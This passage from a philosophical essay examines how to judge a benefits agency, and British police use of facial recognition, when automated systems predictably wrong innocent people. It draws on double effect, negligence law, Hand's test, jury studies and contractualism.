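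Officials at the agency that counts savings might protest that they intended only to keep the money, not to cause hardship. The same reasoning would excuse the terror bomber, who, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out, strictly needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether someone harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves a purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful. By this test, the agency is using its honest claimants, since it meets its target partly by keeping their money. Quinn didn't think such treatment was always wrong, only that it takes a greater benefit to justify it.

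### A police threshold that lasted a month

British police chiefs faced a real decision of this kind in 2024. When detectives have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, they can use software to compare it with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The software scores how alike the faces are and returns possible matches. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software.

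In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a review by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had found the facial recognition software more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from the council's own documents that the share of searches returning a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the change the next month.

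At 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean 3,500 searches with a possible match instead of 14,000. These figures include wrong matches as well as right ones, so they don't show how many useful leads the forces lost. The Home Office reports that, at the setting police use, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. Judging the reversal would also require knowing that rate at the higher threshold.

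Nobody on the council had any reason to want wrong matches, which waste detectives' time and leave the culprit free, so by the doctrine's definitions they were side effects. But a police force that judges the software by how many possible matches it returns is similar to the agency that counts every stopped payment as a saving, because wrong matches also raise the total.

The reversal looks worse by Walzer's standard. The chiefs had adopted a way to reduce the harm, then dropped it within weeks because it made policing harder. In their defence, they can point to the checks that follow a match. As the Home Office describes them, a trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms, and police must look for other evidence before they act. If these checks work, a wrong match usually takes up some of an officer's time and does not harm the person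 in the photograph. The chiefs could also argue that much of the harm from losing leads would have fallen on victims of crime.

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a wrong match. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), published by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, summarises the police inspectorate's later findings. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Police did not always record their use of the software, and in some cases officers relied on a possible match without checking it enough. This weakens the chiefs' main defence, since they went back to the lower threshold on the understanding that officers would catch its mistakes.

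The chiefs also did little to answer for the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data, learned of the bias more than a year after the chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police were now using, the Home Office and the council refused to say.

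Police forces are still waiting for a replacement algorithm. By the end of 2025 the Home Office had bought one that it could run with no significant difference between groups, and it planned to try it out early in 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said forces would get it "from next year". The government also promised a specific law and a watchdog that could seek injunctions against forces that break the rules. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plans but said they lacked detail, including on who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable. As of mid-November, the bill had not come before Parliament.

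### Convicting the innocent

Philosophers of punishment have long argued about predictable mistakes. In the first half of the twentieth century, they debated whether officials could ever be justified in deliberately punishing an innocent person. John Rawls replied by distinguishing ordinary legal punishment from an invented institution he called "telishment", whose officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent man whenever they think it would benefit society. Rawls thought that even a utilitarian would be very unlikely to approve of telishment, because the risk of it going wrong would be so great.

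George Schedler argued in *Can Retributivists Support Legal Punishment?* (1980) that retributivists can't consistently support legal punishment. Retributivists believe that only the guilty deserve punishment and that it is wrong to punish anyone else. They often accuse utilitarians of being willing to sacrifice an innocent person for the general good. But every court system will convict some innocent people, and everyone who supports such a system knows this.

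Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, answered in 1983 that retributivists object to punishing innocent people on purpose, and that a court doesn't do this when it convicts an innocent defendant after a fair trial. Others have given similar replies. On this view, retributivists can support courts for the same sort of reason they support roads, although both predictably do terrible harm to some people who don't deserve it.

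This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and the benefits agency can use it too. An agency that cut off honest people to frighten others would be practising a kind of telishment, while one that stops them by mistake is more like a court. But the answer doesn't settle how many mistakes are acceptable. A court that convicted everyone who was probably guilty wouldn't intend to punish the innocent either, and it would convict far more of them. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent suffer. Taken literally, his ratio means that a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above ten elevenths, or about 91%. A policy-setter who prefers Setting A to Setting B has to weigh the errors the other way. Losing a few weeks' benefits is much less serious than going to prison, but the policy-setter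 would need to show that the difference is large enough to justify this weighting.

Courts also hear defendants before punishing them, whereas the agents stop the payment first and the claimant must then appeal. If the agency sent a warning letter before stopping the payment, it would remove this difference, which is another reason to send one.

A further question is what the state owes to people it convicts by mistake. *Innocence Lost*, a later paper on punishment, argues for a theory based on the difference between forfeiting a right and having it infringed. On such a theory, a guilty person has forfeited the right not to be punished, but an innocent convict still has it, and the state infringes it however fair the trial was. An honest claimant likewise keeps her right to the money, so the agency owes her the arrears even if it was permitted to run the system.

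### The agents do aim at this claimant

Wrongly stopping a woman's payment differs from the tactical bomber's raid because her payment is the agents' target, while the civilians who die in the raid happen to be near the target. She is more like someone whose house a pilot bombs because a map wrongly marks it as an ammunition store.

A human clerk is the simplest case to begin with, because it avoids the question of whether software has beliefs and intentions. A clerk who stops the woman's payment because he thinks she is cheating intends to stop her payment. He doesn't intend to stop an honest person's payment, although he does stop one. In the same way, Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but didn't intend to marry his mother. If the clerk had good grounds for his belief, his mistake excuses him. Double effect doesn't apply, because he didn't foresee the harm.

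The policy-setter can't use the same excuse. She doesn't know which of the agents' judgements will be false, but she knows that about 9,800 of them will be. She is like a port doctor who keeps all the passengers on a ship because he knows that three of them have a disease but can't yet tell which three. Keeping the healthy passengers aboard does nothing to stop the disease, and he would be just as happy if they had never sailed, but he still keeps them there deliberately.

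The wrongful stops still count as side effects under the traditional conditions, since they don't help to catch fraud. Quinn's version is less favourable to the agency. The policy-setter has the agents stop payment on every claim above the threshold to prevent fraud, and losing the payment is what harms the honest claimants. If this counts as deliberately involving them, Setting A needs a stronger justification than it would if they were only bystanders. Quinn's account seems right about this, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate how much stronger the justification must be.

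She might reply that the agents aim at particular people and she doesn't. In *Foreseeing Intended Harm*, Enoch considers a related case in which a political leader deciding whether to go to war foresees that some soldiers will commit war crimes, perhaps by intentionally harming innocent people. Enoch argues that the leader still foresees this harm without intending it. The leader must take it into account, but it doesn't necessarily make the war unjustified. Enoch also argues that the crimes should count for no more than the harm they do, though he discusses a weaker view on which their wrongness adds some weight.

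If a leader merely foresees murders that soldiers intend, then a policy-setter seems merely to foresee mistaken stops that her agents aim at. On Enoch's main view, she should weigh these stops by the hardship they cause. The weaker view would probably add nothing, since software that makes a mistake isn't committing a crime.

But soldiers who commit war crimes usually break their orders, while the agents follow the policy-setter's instructions when they stop a claim above the threshold. If a general ordered soldiers to shoot everyone in a grey coat, knowing that some civilians wore grey coats, he couldn't say that the shootings were only the soldiers' idea. Enoch's argument therefore fits better where agents depart from their instructions, for example by stopping claims that score below the threshold. He may not mind this limit, since he has long doubted that the difference between intending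 and foreseeing matters in itself for states.

### Whether a purpose can make a policy wrong

Judith Thomson's objection, that people don't find out what they may do by examining their own intentions, threatens the whole view. Suppose an official asks the agency's lawyer whether she may choose Setting A. It would be ridiculous for the lawyer to answer that it depends on what the official hopes will happen. The lawyer ought to ask about the error figures, the alternatives and the appeals process. Thomson thinks that secretly hoping honest claimants would suffer would make the official a worse person but wouldn't make a permissible setting impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar position to David McCarthy and T. M. Scanlon, who hold that a bad intention can show what was wrong with someone's reasoning without making the act itself wrong.

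Thomson seems to be right that officials' private hopes don't make a policy easier or harder to justify. If a kind official replaced a cruel one and nothing else changed, honest claimants would be no better off. But an agency's purpose is usually more than what its officials hope for. It can be written into targets, bonuses and the instructions to the appeals desk, which the lawyer could read without asking about anyone's state of mind.

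They also affect whether the policy is justified. If the agency counts every stopped payment as a gain, moving from Setting B to Setting A appears to be worth £11.84 million. If it counts only fraud, the move is worth £4 million, and the agency must weigh that gain against the harm to 7,840 honest people. The lawyer can reasonably ask which calculation the agency used. Since *Padfield* in 1968, English courts have also required ministers to use their powers to promote the aims of the Act that grants them, and a court can overturn a decision that a public body took for an improper purpose.

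Thomson could answer that the second calculation is the correct one, so whether the policy is justified depends on that calculation, whatever the agency intended. This is largely true, and it means giving up much of the traditional doctrine. It leaves a rule about reasons, under which nobody may count as a benefit of a policy anything gained by harming the people it wrongly stops. This rule doesn't require a state to have intentions, and a benefits agency could apply it by changing how it calculates its savings. But it depends on the distinction between means and by-products, so the problem that Loop, the case in which the side track curves back to the main line, raises for that distinction is also a problem for the rule.

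### Knobe's chairman

People may also be unable to tell side effects from intended effects before they have decided whether they approve of the act. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Some read about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The others read the same story, except that the programme helps the environment, which the chairman doesn't care about either.

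Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had caused it intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the help said the same, although his attitude was identical in both stories. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether an order moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Other researchers have replicated the result many times. Alan Leslie, Knobe and Adam Cohen found it among preschool children in 2006, and the Many Labs 2 project, which retested 28 findings from psychology, replicated it in 2018 with several thousand people from many countries.

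One worry about double effect is that people may call a harm a side effect because they already think it permissible. If so, calling it a side effect can't help show that it is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who turns a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. People may be inclined to say that this person intended the workman's death, but not to say so of someone who turned the trolley to save five lives, although the death plays the same role in both cases.

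The experiments don't refute the doctrine, because doing something intentionally isn't quite the same as intending it. Knobe's chairman wasn't trying to harm the environment, and a defender of double effect can call the damage an unintended side effect and still blame him for his indifference. He would also fail Walzer's test, since he made no attempt to reduce the harm. But the results do weaken one source of support for the doctrine. Much of its appeal comes from people's judgements about cases such as the two bombers, and those judgements are less independent than they appear if moral disapproval affects what people describe as intended. The same bias could affect an inquiry into a benefits agency, because people who already disliked the policy would tend to say that it had cut off honest claimants intentionally. The inquiry would do better to look at what the agency counted as success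 and how it responded when its errors fell.

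## The view that only a careless policy is to blame

When an accident injures someone, courts usually ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, and spend little time on what the defendant intended. People who hold the third view would judge a policy-setter the same way and blame her only for carelessness, however many errors she expected.

Kenneth Simons, an American law professor, defended a view of this kind in "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012). His argument depends on the distinction between individualized knowledge, which is knowing that you will hurt a particular person, and statistical knowledge, which is knowing only that you will hurt somebody.

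### Agatha, Bertha, Clara and Eleanor

He explains the division with several characters. Agatha builds a tunnel and takes every reasonable precaution, but tunnelling is dangerous, and she expects some of her workers to get hurt. Bertha also builds a tunnel but takes less care than she should. Clara sees a man in the road and drives over him. Eleanor crushes a trapped worker because that is the only way to save her tunnel.

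All of them expect to harm somebody and none needs to want to, but courts would treat them very differently. Agatha has done nothing wrong. Bertha is negligent, or reckless if she realised how dangerous her shortcuts were, and is at fault for the injuries that proper care would have prevented. Clara and Eleanor are knowing wrongdoers and could face a murder charge if their victims die.

Clara and Eleanor differ from Agatha because they have individualized knowledge. Each has a particular man in front of her, could spare him by stopping, and goes ahead. Agatha is never in that position, and could avoid the injuries only by not building the tunnel. Certainty of doing harm doesn't explain the difference. Agatha may be the most certain of the three, since it is almost inconceivable that nobody will get hurt on a big enough project, whereas Clara's man might roll clear. The number of victims doesn't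 explain it either, because Agatha may expect a dozen injuries and Clara expects one.

Eleanor is the most instructive of the four because she has the same purpose as Agatha. Hardly anyone thinks the tunnel is valuable enough to justify killing one trapped man, even if it is valuable enough to justify the injuries that Agatha expects, and perhaps a death or two among them.

A benefits agency could employ people like all four. A policy-setter who compares several thresholds and picks a defensible one is like Agatha, and one who accepts the supplier's default and never looks at the appeals is like Bertha. A clerk who leaves a claimant's payments stopped after payslips show that the stop was a mistake is like Clara. Eleanor's counterpart is a manager who knows that a particular woman is honest but withholds her money because correcting her record would take the whole system offline for a day.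 Whether "the agency" knew it was harming honest people therefore depends on who knew what, and when.

### Three jobs for knowledge

Simons's case for treating Agatha differently rests on what lawyers use the idea of knowledge for. He finds three jobs.

One is to grade wrongs. *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons 2014) sets out the usual ranking in American criminal law. Causing harm on purpose is worst, followed by causing it knowingly, recklessly (aware of a substantial risk), and negligently (unaware of a risk one should have noticed). Killing someone knowingly is typically murder, while doing so recklessly is often only manslaughter. If statistical knowledge counted as knowledge for this purpose, Agatha would rank above a man who fires a gun into the air in a busy street for fun and kills someone, which can't be right.

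Some evidence suggests that ordinary people don't put much weight on the probability of harm. Simons reports an experiment by Francis Shen and colleagues, who asked people to sort short stories into the legal categories and set a punishment for each. Participants could reliably tell purpose from knowledge, recklessness from negligence, and negligence from blameless conduct, but not knowledge from recklessness. Simons suggests that people don't see why a mere increase in risk should decide how guilty someone is. This supports his case against condemning Agatha for her near-certainty, and it suggests that the legal ranking of knowledge above recklessness, on which the first job depends, has less popular support than its drafters assumed.

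Some kinds of liability also require knowledge. For example, a company may break the law only if it *knowingly* hires undocumented workers. Simons points out that a company as large as Wal-Mart can be statistically certain that thousands of its workers are undocumented, however vigorously it screens them, and argues that this shouldn't make it guilty. American law on workplace injuries raises the same issue. In most states, injured workers receive fixed compensation and can't sue their employer unless the employer injured them intentionally, and some states count an injury as intentional if the employer knew it was substantially certain to happen. If statistical knowledge were enough, every builder of a long tunnel would lose this protection as soon as digging began, because it would know that some workers were substantially certain to be injured.

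The third job, requiring a stronger justification, matters most for a threshold. Agatha can defend herself by showing that the tunnel was worth building and that further precautions would have cost too much for the safety they added. Eleanor can't say that the tunnel was worth more than the man. She would need a far weightier reason, such as saving several other lives, and a court might reject even that. Similarly, the policy-setter may weigh public money against the hardship of honest claimants when she chooses between Settings A and B, but the clerk with the payslips may not defend himself by saying that correcting mistakes is poor value for money.

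American lawyers have written this division into the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Its definition of intent, like Sidgwick's, includes results that the actor knows are substantially certain to follow, so it too could make wrongdoers of too many people. A comment on the definition therefore discusses a landowner putting up a high-rise, who can predict that some builders will be seriously injured, a railway company that can be sure its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife-maker who knows that some customers will cut themselves. According to the comment, none of them causes these injuries intentionally. It recommends limiting the substantial-certainty test to cases where the actor knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on someone in a small group in one place. The agency's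 980,000 honest claimants are scattered across a country, so the test would not apply to them.

The comment describes and organizes what courts do, so a critic such as Heinzerling could fairly ask what justifies its rule, since a builder who was only a statistic beforehand is injured just as badly. The best answer is that a court gives full weight to Agatha's workers when it asks whether she took enough care, and if she didn't, each of them has a claim. Under the rule, she just hasn't committed a wrong more serious than carelessness. Simons supports the rule with the principle that repeating a justified act adds no fault, though he makes an exception for high risks concentrated on particular people.

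### What care requires in setting a threshold

If care separates Agatha from Bertha, it needs a clear definition. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947. Omitting a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm it would be expected to prevent multiplied by the size of that harm. Applying this test to a threshold means checking whether the policy-setter measured the error rate, whether she weighed the harms on both sides, whether a better setting was available without much added burden, and whether the agency found and corrected errors once the system was running.

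The easiest way to measure the error rate underestimates it. Suppose the agency runs Setting A and counts a stop as mistaken only when the claimant wins an appeal. Many honest people won't appeal, because they are ill, don't understand the letter, or find work. If only 30% of those wrongly stopped appeal and win, the agency will record 2,940 mistakes and conclude that 11% of its stops are wrong, when the true figure is 38%. Instead, the agency should pick 500 stopped claims at random and have staff investigate each one thoroughly. They would find about 190 honest claims, and the agency could be fairly confident that the true share of wrongful stops was between 34% and 42%. The same check would expose a supplier who had faked the tests and was selling Setting A as Setting B, since a sample from B should contain only about 70 honest claims.

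This audit would take one person about a third of a year at an hour a claim, and would cost little more than a penny per claim when spread over a million claims. A landlord with forty applicants couldn't run a similar audit because he has too few cases to measure. So even if the number of wrongful stops doesn't make a large agency guiltier than a small one, its size raises the standard of care, because it can find out things for very little money that a small organisation can't.

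Hand's test can be applied to the two settings with invented prices. Each paid fraud costs £1,000, as before, and each extra member of staff costs £40,000 a year. The second row of the table uses the earlier example in which staff check only the claims that score between the two thresholds. The third row assumes that staff would make mistakes at the same rates if they checked every stop under Setting B.

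| Precaution | Extra fraud paid | Extra staff | Wrongful stops avoided | Cost per stop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from A to B | £4,000,000 | none | 7,840 | £510 |
| Keep A, but check the claims between the thresholds | £1,000,000 | £320,000 | 7,056 | £187 |
| Keep B, but check every stop | £3,000,000 | £360,000 | 1,764 | £1,905 |

An official who prefers A to B must believe that the average wrongful stop does less than £510 of harm. She might be right. Some claimants have savings and get their money back within days, though others fall behind on the rent and suffer the effects for months. But even if she is right, she should have hired the staff, unless the average harm is below £187. Setting A without those checks therefore looks careless, and one can say so without settling the harder question of whether A is better than B.

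Setting B is much easier to defend. Sparing one more honest claimant would cost £1,905, and a careful official could reasonably doubt that the average wrongful stop does that much harm. Taxpayers could still complain that she didn't have staff review the middling claims, which would catch 3,000 more frauds. But the review would also wrongly stop another 784 people, so honest claimants could not make that complaint.

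These verdicts depend on the price we put on hardship. But the warning letter and a phone line that somebody answers are so cheap that we hardly need the calculation to justify them.

The negligence standard also limits who has a complaint. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim has to show that proper care would probably have prevented her loss. If the agency's fault was running Setting A without checks, the 1,960 people who would have lost their payments under B as well can't show this, because staff would never have looked at their claims. The other 7,840 can show it, because each would have had a nine in ten chance of keeping their payments under B, and a civil court requires only that this outcome was more likely than not. About 784 of them would have lost their payments anyway, but nobody can tell which ones.

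Victims of a careless agency might not win damages in court. In *Jones v Department of Employment*, in the late 1980s, the English Court of Appeal held that an official deciding a benefit claim owed the claimant no duty of care, and left him to rely on his right of appeal. The view uses negligence law's way of judging fault, but doesn't imply that victims will win damages.

The policy-setter also cannot defend herself by showing that every other agency uses the supplier's default. Hand rejected that argument in 1932, in a case about two tugs that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand still found the owners at fault, reasoning that a whole trade may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

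The last part of the standard applies after an agency has chosen its policy. Claims change, so an agency that measured its errors in January may in effect be running a different policy by December, even if its threshold is the same. It also has to be able to find its mistakes. Inspectors found that British police forces didn't always record their use of facial recognition, and a force can't trace the effects of a wrong match if it has no record of the search. Once an error has come to light, correcting it is more than a matter of good management, because every day that the agency knowingly leaves an honest woman without her money, it behaves less like Agatha and more like Clara.

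### Does doing the sums make it worse?

A policy-setter who meets this standard will leave a record showing that she expected 1,960 wrongful stops, put a price on them and decided that avoiding them would cost too much. Many people would find that record chilling, and a claimant's lawyer would certainly read it aloud in court.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that companies fare worse in court for keeping files like this. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he reported an experiment on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered an account of a car accident. The accounts differed in whether the carmaker had analysed the risk beforehand, and in what kind of analysis it had done. Viscusi wanted to know whether people would award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

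People were no less likely to award punitive damages when the company had done a sound cost-benefit analysis, and in one summary Viscusi writes that such analyses made the awards more frequent. He also found that the penalty rose when the company had used a higher value of life, as government agencies do. The participants seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point when choosing their own.

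The finding about the value of life is the hardest to square with a defense of the jurors. Jurors might reasonably punish a company for placing a low value on life. But a company that places a higher value on life will spend more on safety, so if jurors were punishing indifference, their awards should have fallen as that value rose.

Viscusi connects the experiment with two real verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to people in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had compared the risk of such fires with the cost of changing the design. The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion. In the other case, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died in 1994 when the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. A stronger latch would have cost Chrysler $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle. The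 jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages, but an appeals court set the award aside.

Viscusi argues that jurors in such a case are likely to compare 50 cents per vehicle with the death of a child. They should instead compare the cost of fitting the latch to every vehicle with the number of deaths it could be expected to prevent. The victim was only a statistical one when Chrysler did its calculation, but by the time of the trial he was a particular child whom the jurors could identify.

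However, the Chrysler jurors had good reason to be angry if they believed the family's lawyers, who accused the company of working out that a repair would cost it more, in bad publicity and lost sales, than hiding the defect and fighting the lawsuits. In a calculation like that, a child's death counts only as a legal expense. Jurors could object to that without objecting to calculation in general. A benefits agency would deserve the same anger if it weighed wrongful stops in its file only by the cost of processing appeals, so the contents of the file matter much more than its existence.

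The participants answered as individuals about a hypothetical accident, without a trial, and some scholars of juries have questioned how much judges and legislators can learn from such studies. Still, MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, wrote that the result should surprise nobody after the uproar over the Ford Pinto, when the public learned that Ford had relied on a cost-benefit analysis in deciding against an $11 safety change to each car. Viscusi, in the later *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how lawyers presented the analysis at trial. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi also found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than members of the public did. That should somewhat reassure a public agency,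 which is more likely to have to explain its threshold to a judge than to a jury.

Simons replies to the worry by arguing that penalising analysis rewards ignorance. He compares two manufacturers. One studies the safety of a design thoroughly and wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its risks. The other does no research because it wants to rush the product to market. The second knows less about the harm it will do, yet it is plainly more culpable. If people were guilty because they knew the expected harm, the second manufacturer would have avoided guilt by doing no research.

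In *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, Viscusi treats General Motors' troubles over its recall of faulty ignition switches as typical of how loosely corporations analyse risk. In a companion article, *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), he attributes this neglect to the hostility that such analyses had met in court. He proposes that the law should protect companies that analyse the risks of their products, but also that companies should value lives more highly than they have done, at no less than the $9.1 million that American regulators then used for transport. Fear of juries is hard to prove as the cause, since a company has other reasons for not looking closely at its own defects. But the incentive is real, and a benefits agency would face it too, because an official who expects to be condemned for knowing her error rate has a good reason not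 to measure it.

Viscusi accepts that a company can do an extensive analysis and still choose too little safety, and he would make liability depend on that choice rather than on the analysis. Simons's first manufacturer is likewise less culpable than the second, but not innocent, since it misjudged the benefits. The word "careless" is therefore ambiguous in this view. An official might measure everything, weigh it honestly and still pick Setting A without checks, because she sincerely thinks a few weeks without benefits is a minor nuisance. Her policy is careless by the standard of negligence law, where sincerity is no defence, but she wasn't careless in the everyday sense, unlike the official who accepted the supplier's default and happened to get B. It seems best to say that her agency wronged the people it should have spared, and that she deserves some blame for undervaluing them.

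### When a policy is as bad as knowing harm

Simons allows that some policies deserve more than the mild condemnation that goes with negligence, even though the people who adopted them had only statistical knowledge of the harm and could not have named a victim.

One exception is for people who repeatedly defy a standard they know applies to them. Suppose a court rules that the agency must warn claimants before it stops their payments, and the agency keeps stopping them without warning. It still doesn't know which of its stops will affect honest people, but it knows each time that it is breaking a rule that exists to protect them. It can therefore no longer call the result an honest misjudgement about how much care was enough.

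The other exception covers a policy so unjustifiable that adopting it is as bad as knowingly harming someone. Criminal law has a similar category. Simons gives the example of a torturer who beats his victim for pleasure and means to keep him alive to prolong the torture. When the victim dies, the torturer hasn't killed him purposely, or even knowingly, since he didn't think death was practically certain. American courts can still convict him of murder, under a rule for killings that show extreme indifference to human life. The same rule covers someone who shoots into an occupied house without knowing whether he will hit anyone, and for no reason that a decent person would consider.

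German and Dutch courts decide some of these cases by asking whether the defendant "accepted" the harm. Simons calls this test notoriously vague, and it would be a poor one for thresholds. A court that applied it literally would again punish people for doing the analysis, because a policy-setter who counted the expected stops, published the figure and signed it off has accepted them, while one who never opened the test results can say that she accepted nothing.

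Deliberate ignorance shouldn't excuse an official either. Many American courts treat a person who suspects the truth and avoids an easy inquiry that would confirm it as if he knew it. Simons gives the example of a man who carries a locked box for a marijuana dealer and never uses the key he has been given. An official is in much the same position if she has heard that the agents are stopping thousands of honest people and leaves the audit unread so that she can deny knowing. Treating her as if she had read it would attribute to her only the knowledge that Agatha has. Having that knowledge is no crime, but her reason for not reading the audit makes her blameworthy.

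Setting A without checks probably falls short of the second exception. It is hard to justify, but it catches 4,000 more frauds than B, and an official could prefer it without despising the people it stops. The case would be different if the supplier offered a free correction that removed 7,000 of the wrongful stops without letting through any more frauds, and the agency declined to install it because the stops were helping it meet a savings target. Nobody at the agency would know the names of the people it would harm, but it would be very hard to explain why that made them any better than the clerk with the payslips.

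## The view that the policy must be acceptable to each person it may wrong

To apply Learned Hand's test of care, a policy-setter adds up costs and benefits across everyone the policy affects. She might defend Setting A by saying that it prevents £4 million more fraud than Setting B. But no single person gains £4 million. If the agency shared the money among its 980,000 honest claimants, each would get £4.08. It would be hard to tell a woman who has fallen behind on her rent that her loss was worth it because many other people gained £4.08.

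Contractualists build a moral theory on this objection. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people must object on their own behalf, and an objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else more. Nobody may add up many small complaints to outweigh one large one. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, who is getting agonising electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Freeing him requires cutting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and Scanlon thinks we should do it however many people are watching.

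We know what will happen to Jones, but when the agency chooses a threshold, it can't tell which claimants will lose their money. Contractualists disagree over what those claimants can complain about.

### Complaints about a risk

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) defends the ex ante version, on which complaints depend on people's prospects, so a small chance of harm gives only a small complaint. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Suppose full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the second has an expected worth of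 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would pick the second, and the same is true of every other child.

An honest claimant can do a similar calculation. Moving from Setting B to Setting A raises her risk of a wrongful stop from 0.2% to 1% and brings her £4.08 if the agency shares out the savings. That is a good bargain for her if a stop would do her less than £510 of harm. Moving from stopping nobody to Setting B is a much better bargain, because it brings her £12.24 for a 0.2% risk. She should accept that unless a stop would do her more than about £6,100 of harm.

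Hand's test also produced £510. When everyone runs the same risk and gets the same share of the gains, assessing the policy for each person separately gives the same answer as adding up its effects on everyone. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as one side of a dilemma, because contractualists who consider only expected outcomes may end up recommending ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

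The two methods give different answers when one group runs the risk and another gets the money. Suppose the savings go to 30 million taxpayers. Moving from B to A then gives each taxpayer 13p, and a claimant has the stronger complaint if a stop would do her more than about £17 of harm. Even Setting B becomes hard to defend, since it saves each taxpayer only 40p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem about Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path. He gets nothing from air travel, so he seems entitled to reject even a tiny risk of falling debris. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a broader principle that lets people pursue their own aims at a small risk to others. The agency could likewise argue that claimants need a benefits system that taxpayers are willing to fund. This is a good argument for some fraud control, but a weaker one for choosing A over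 B.

### Complaints about the outcome

Heinzerling objected that counting only the risk leaves out the harm. The ex post version of contractualism, which Scanlon defended in 1998, avoids this objection by basing complaints on what actually happens to people. Under setting A, 9,800 people therefore have a full complaint, however small their risk looked beforehand. Under setting B, 1,960 people have an equally serious complaint. Scanlon lets numbers break ties between equally strong complaints, so he would have to prefer B.

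But the ex post version also seems to rule out B. If the agency stopped nobody, an honest claimant's worst complaint would be losing £12.24, which is much less serious than losing the rent. The ex post version would therefore rule out any system that makes mistakes, unless unchecked fraud would do comparable harm to somebody. The same reasoning would ban driving, because a pedestrian killed by a careful driver would have been better off in a city without cars. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, have since moved to the ex ante version or to a mixture, such as the one Suikkanen develops in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*.

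Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm show why a mixture is attractive. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But they don't think it may forbid an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see, even if the five patients will die because he brakes. Similarly, a benefits agency could consider people's prospects when it sets the threshold, and the actual harm once it learns that it has stopped an honest person's benefits.

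The ex post version also faces a problem about size, which Steuwer raises with an example about Californian counties. Suppose 10,000 landlords each use the same AI agents to screen forty good tenants, and the agents wrongly reject 1%. Each landlord has a two-in-three chance of rejecting nobody wrongly, while a single national letting company screening all 400,000 applicants could expect 4,000 wrongful rejections. If ex post contractualists discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed, they may have to let the landlords use the agents but forbid the company to, although every applicant faces the same risk. They could reply that Scanlon's test applies to principles, and that a principle allowing all 10,000 landlords to use the agents will also produce about 4,000 wrongful rejections. This seems a good reply, though it means that whether each landlord may use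 the agents depends on what the others do.

Steuwer also argues that ex post contractualists can't consistently treat two policies alike just because they expect the same total loss. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, agrees but doesn't think this is a defect. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because there may be nobody inside to whom you owe a justification. A single stopped claim is a little like the box, since there may be no honest person behind it, but the agency knows that thousands of the 25,800 claims it stops under Setting A belong to honest people.

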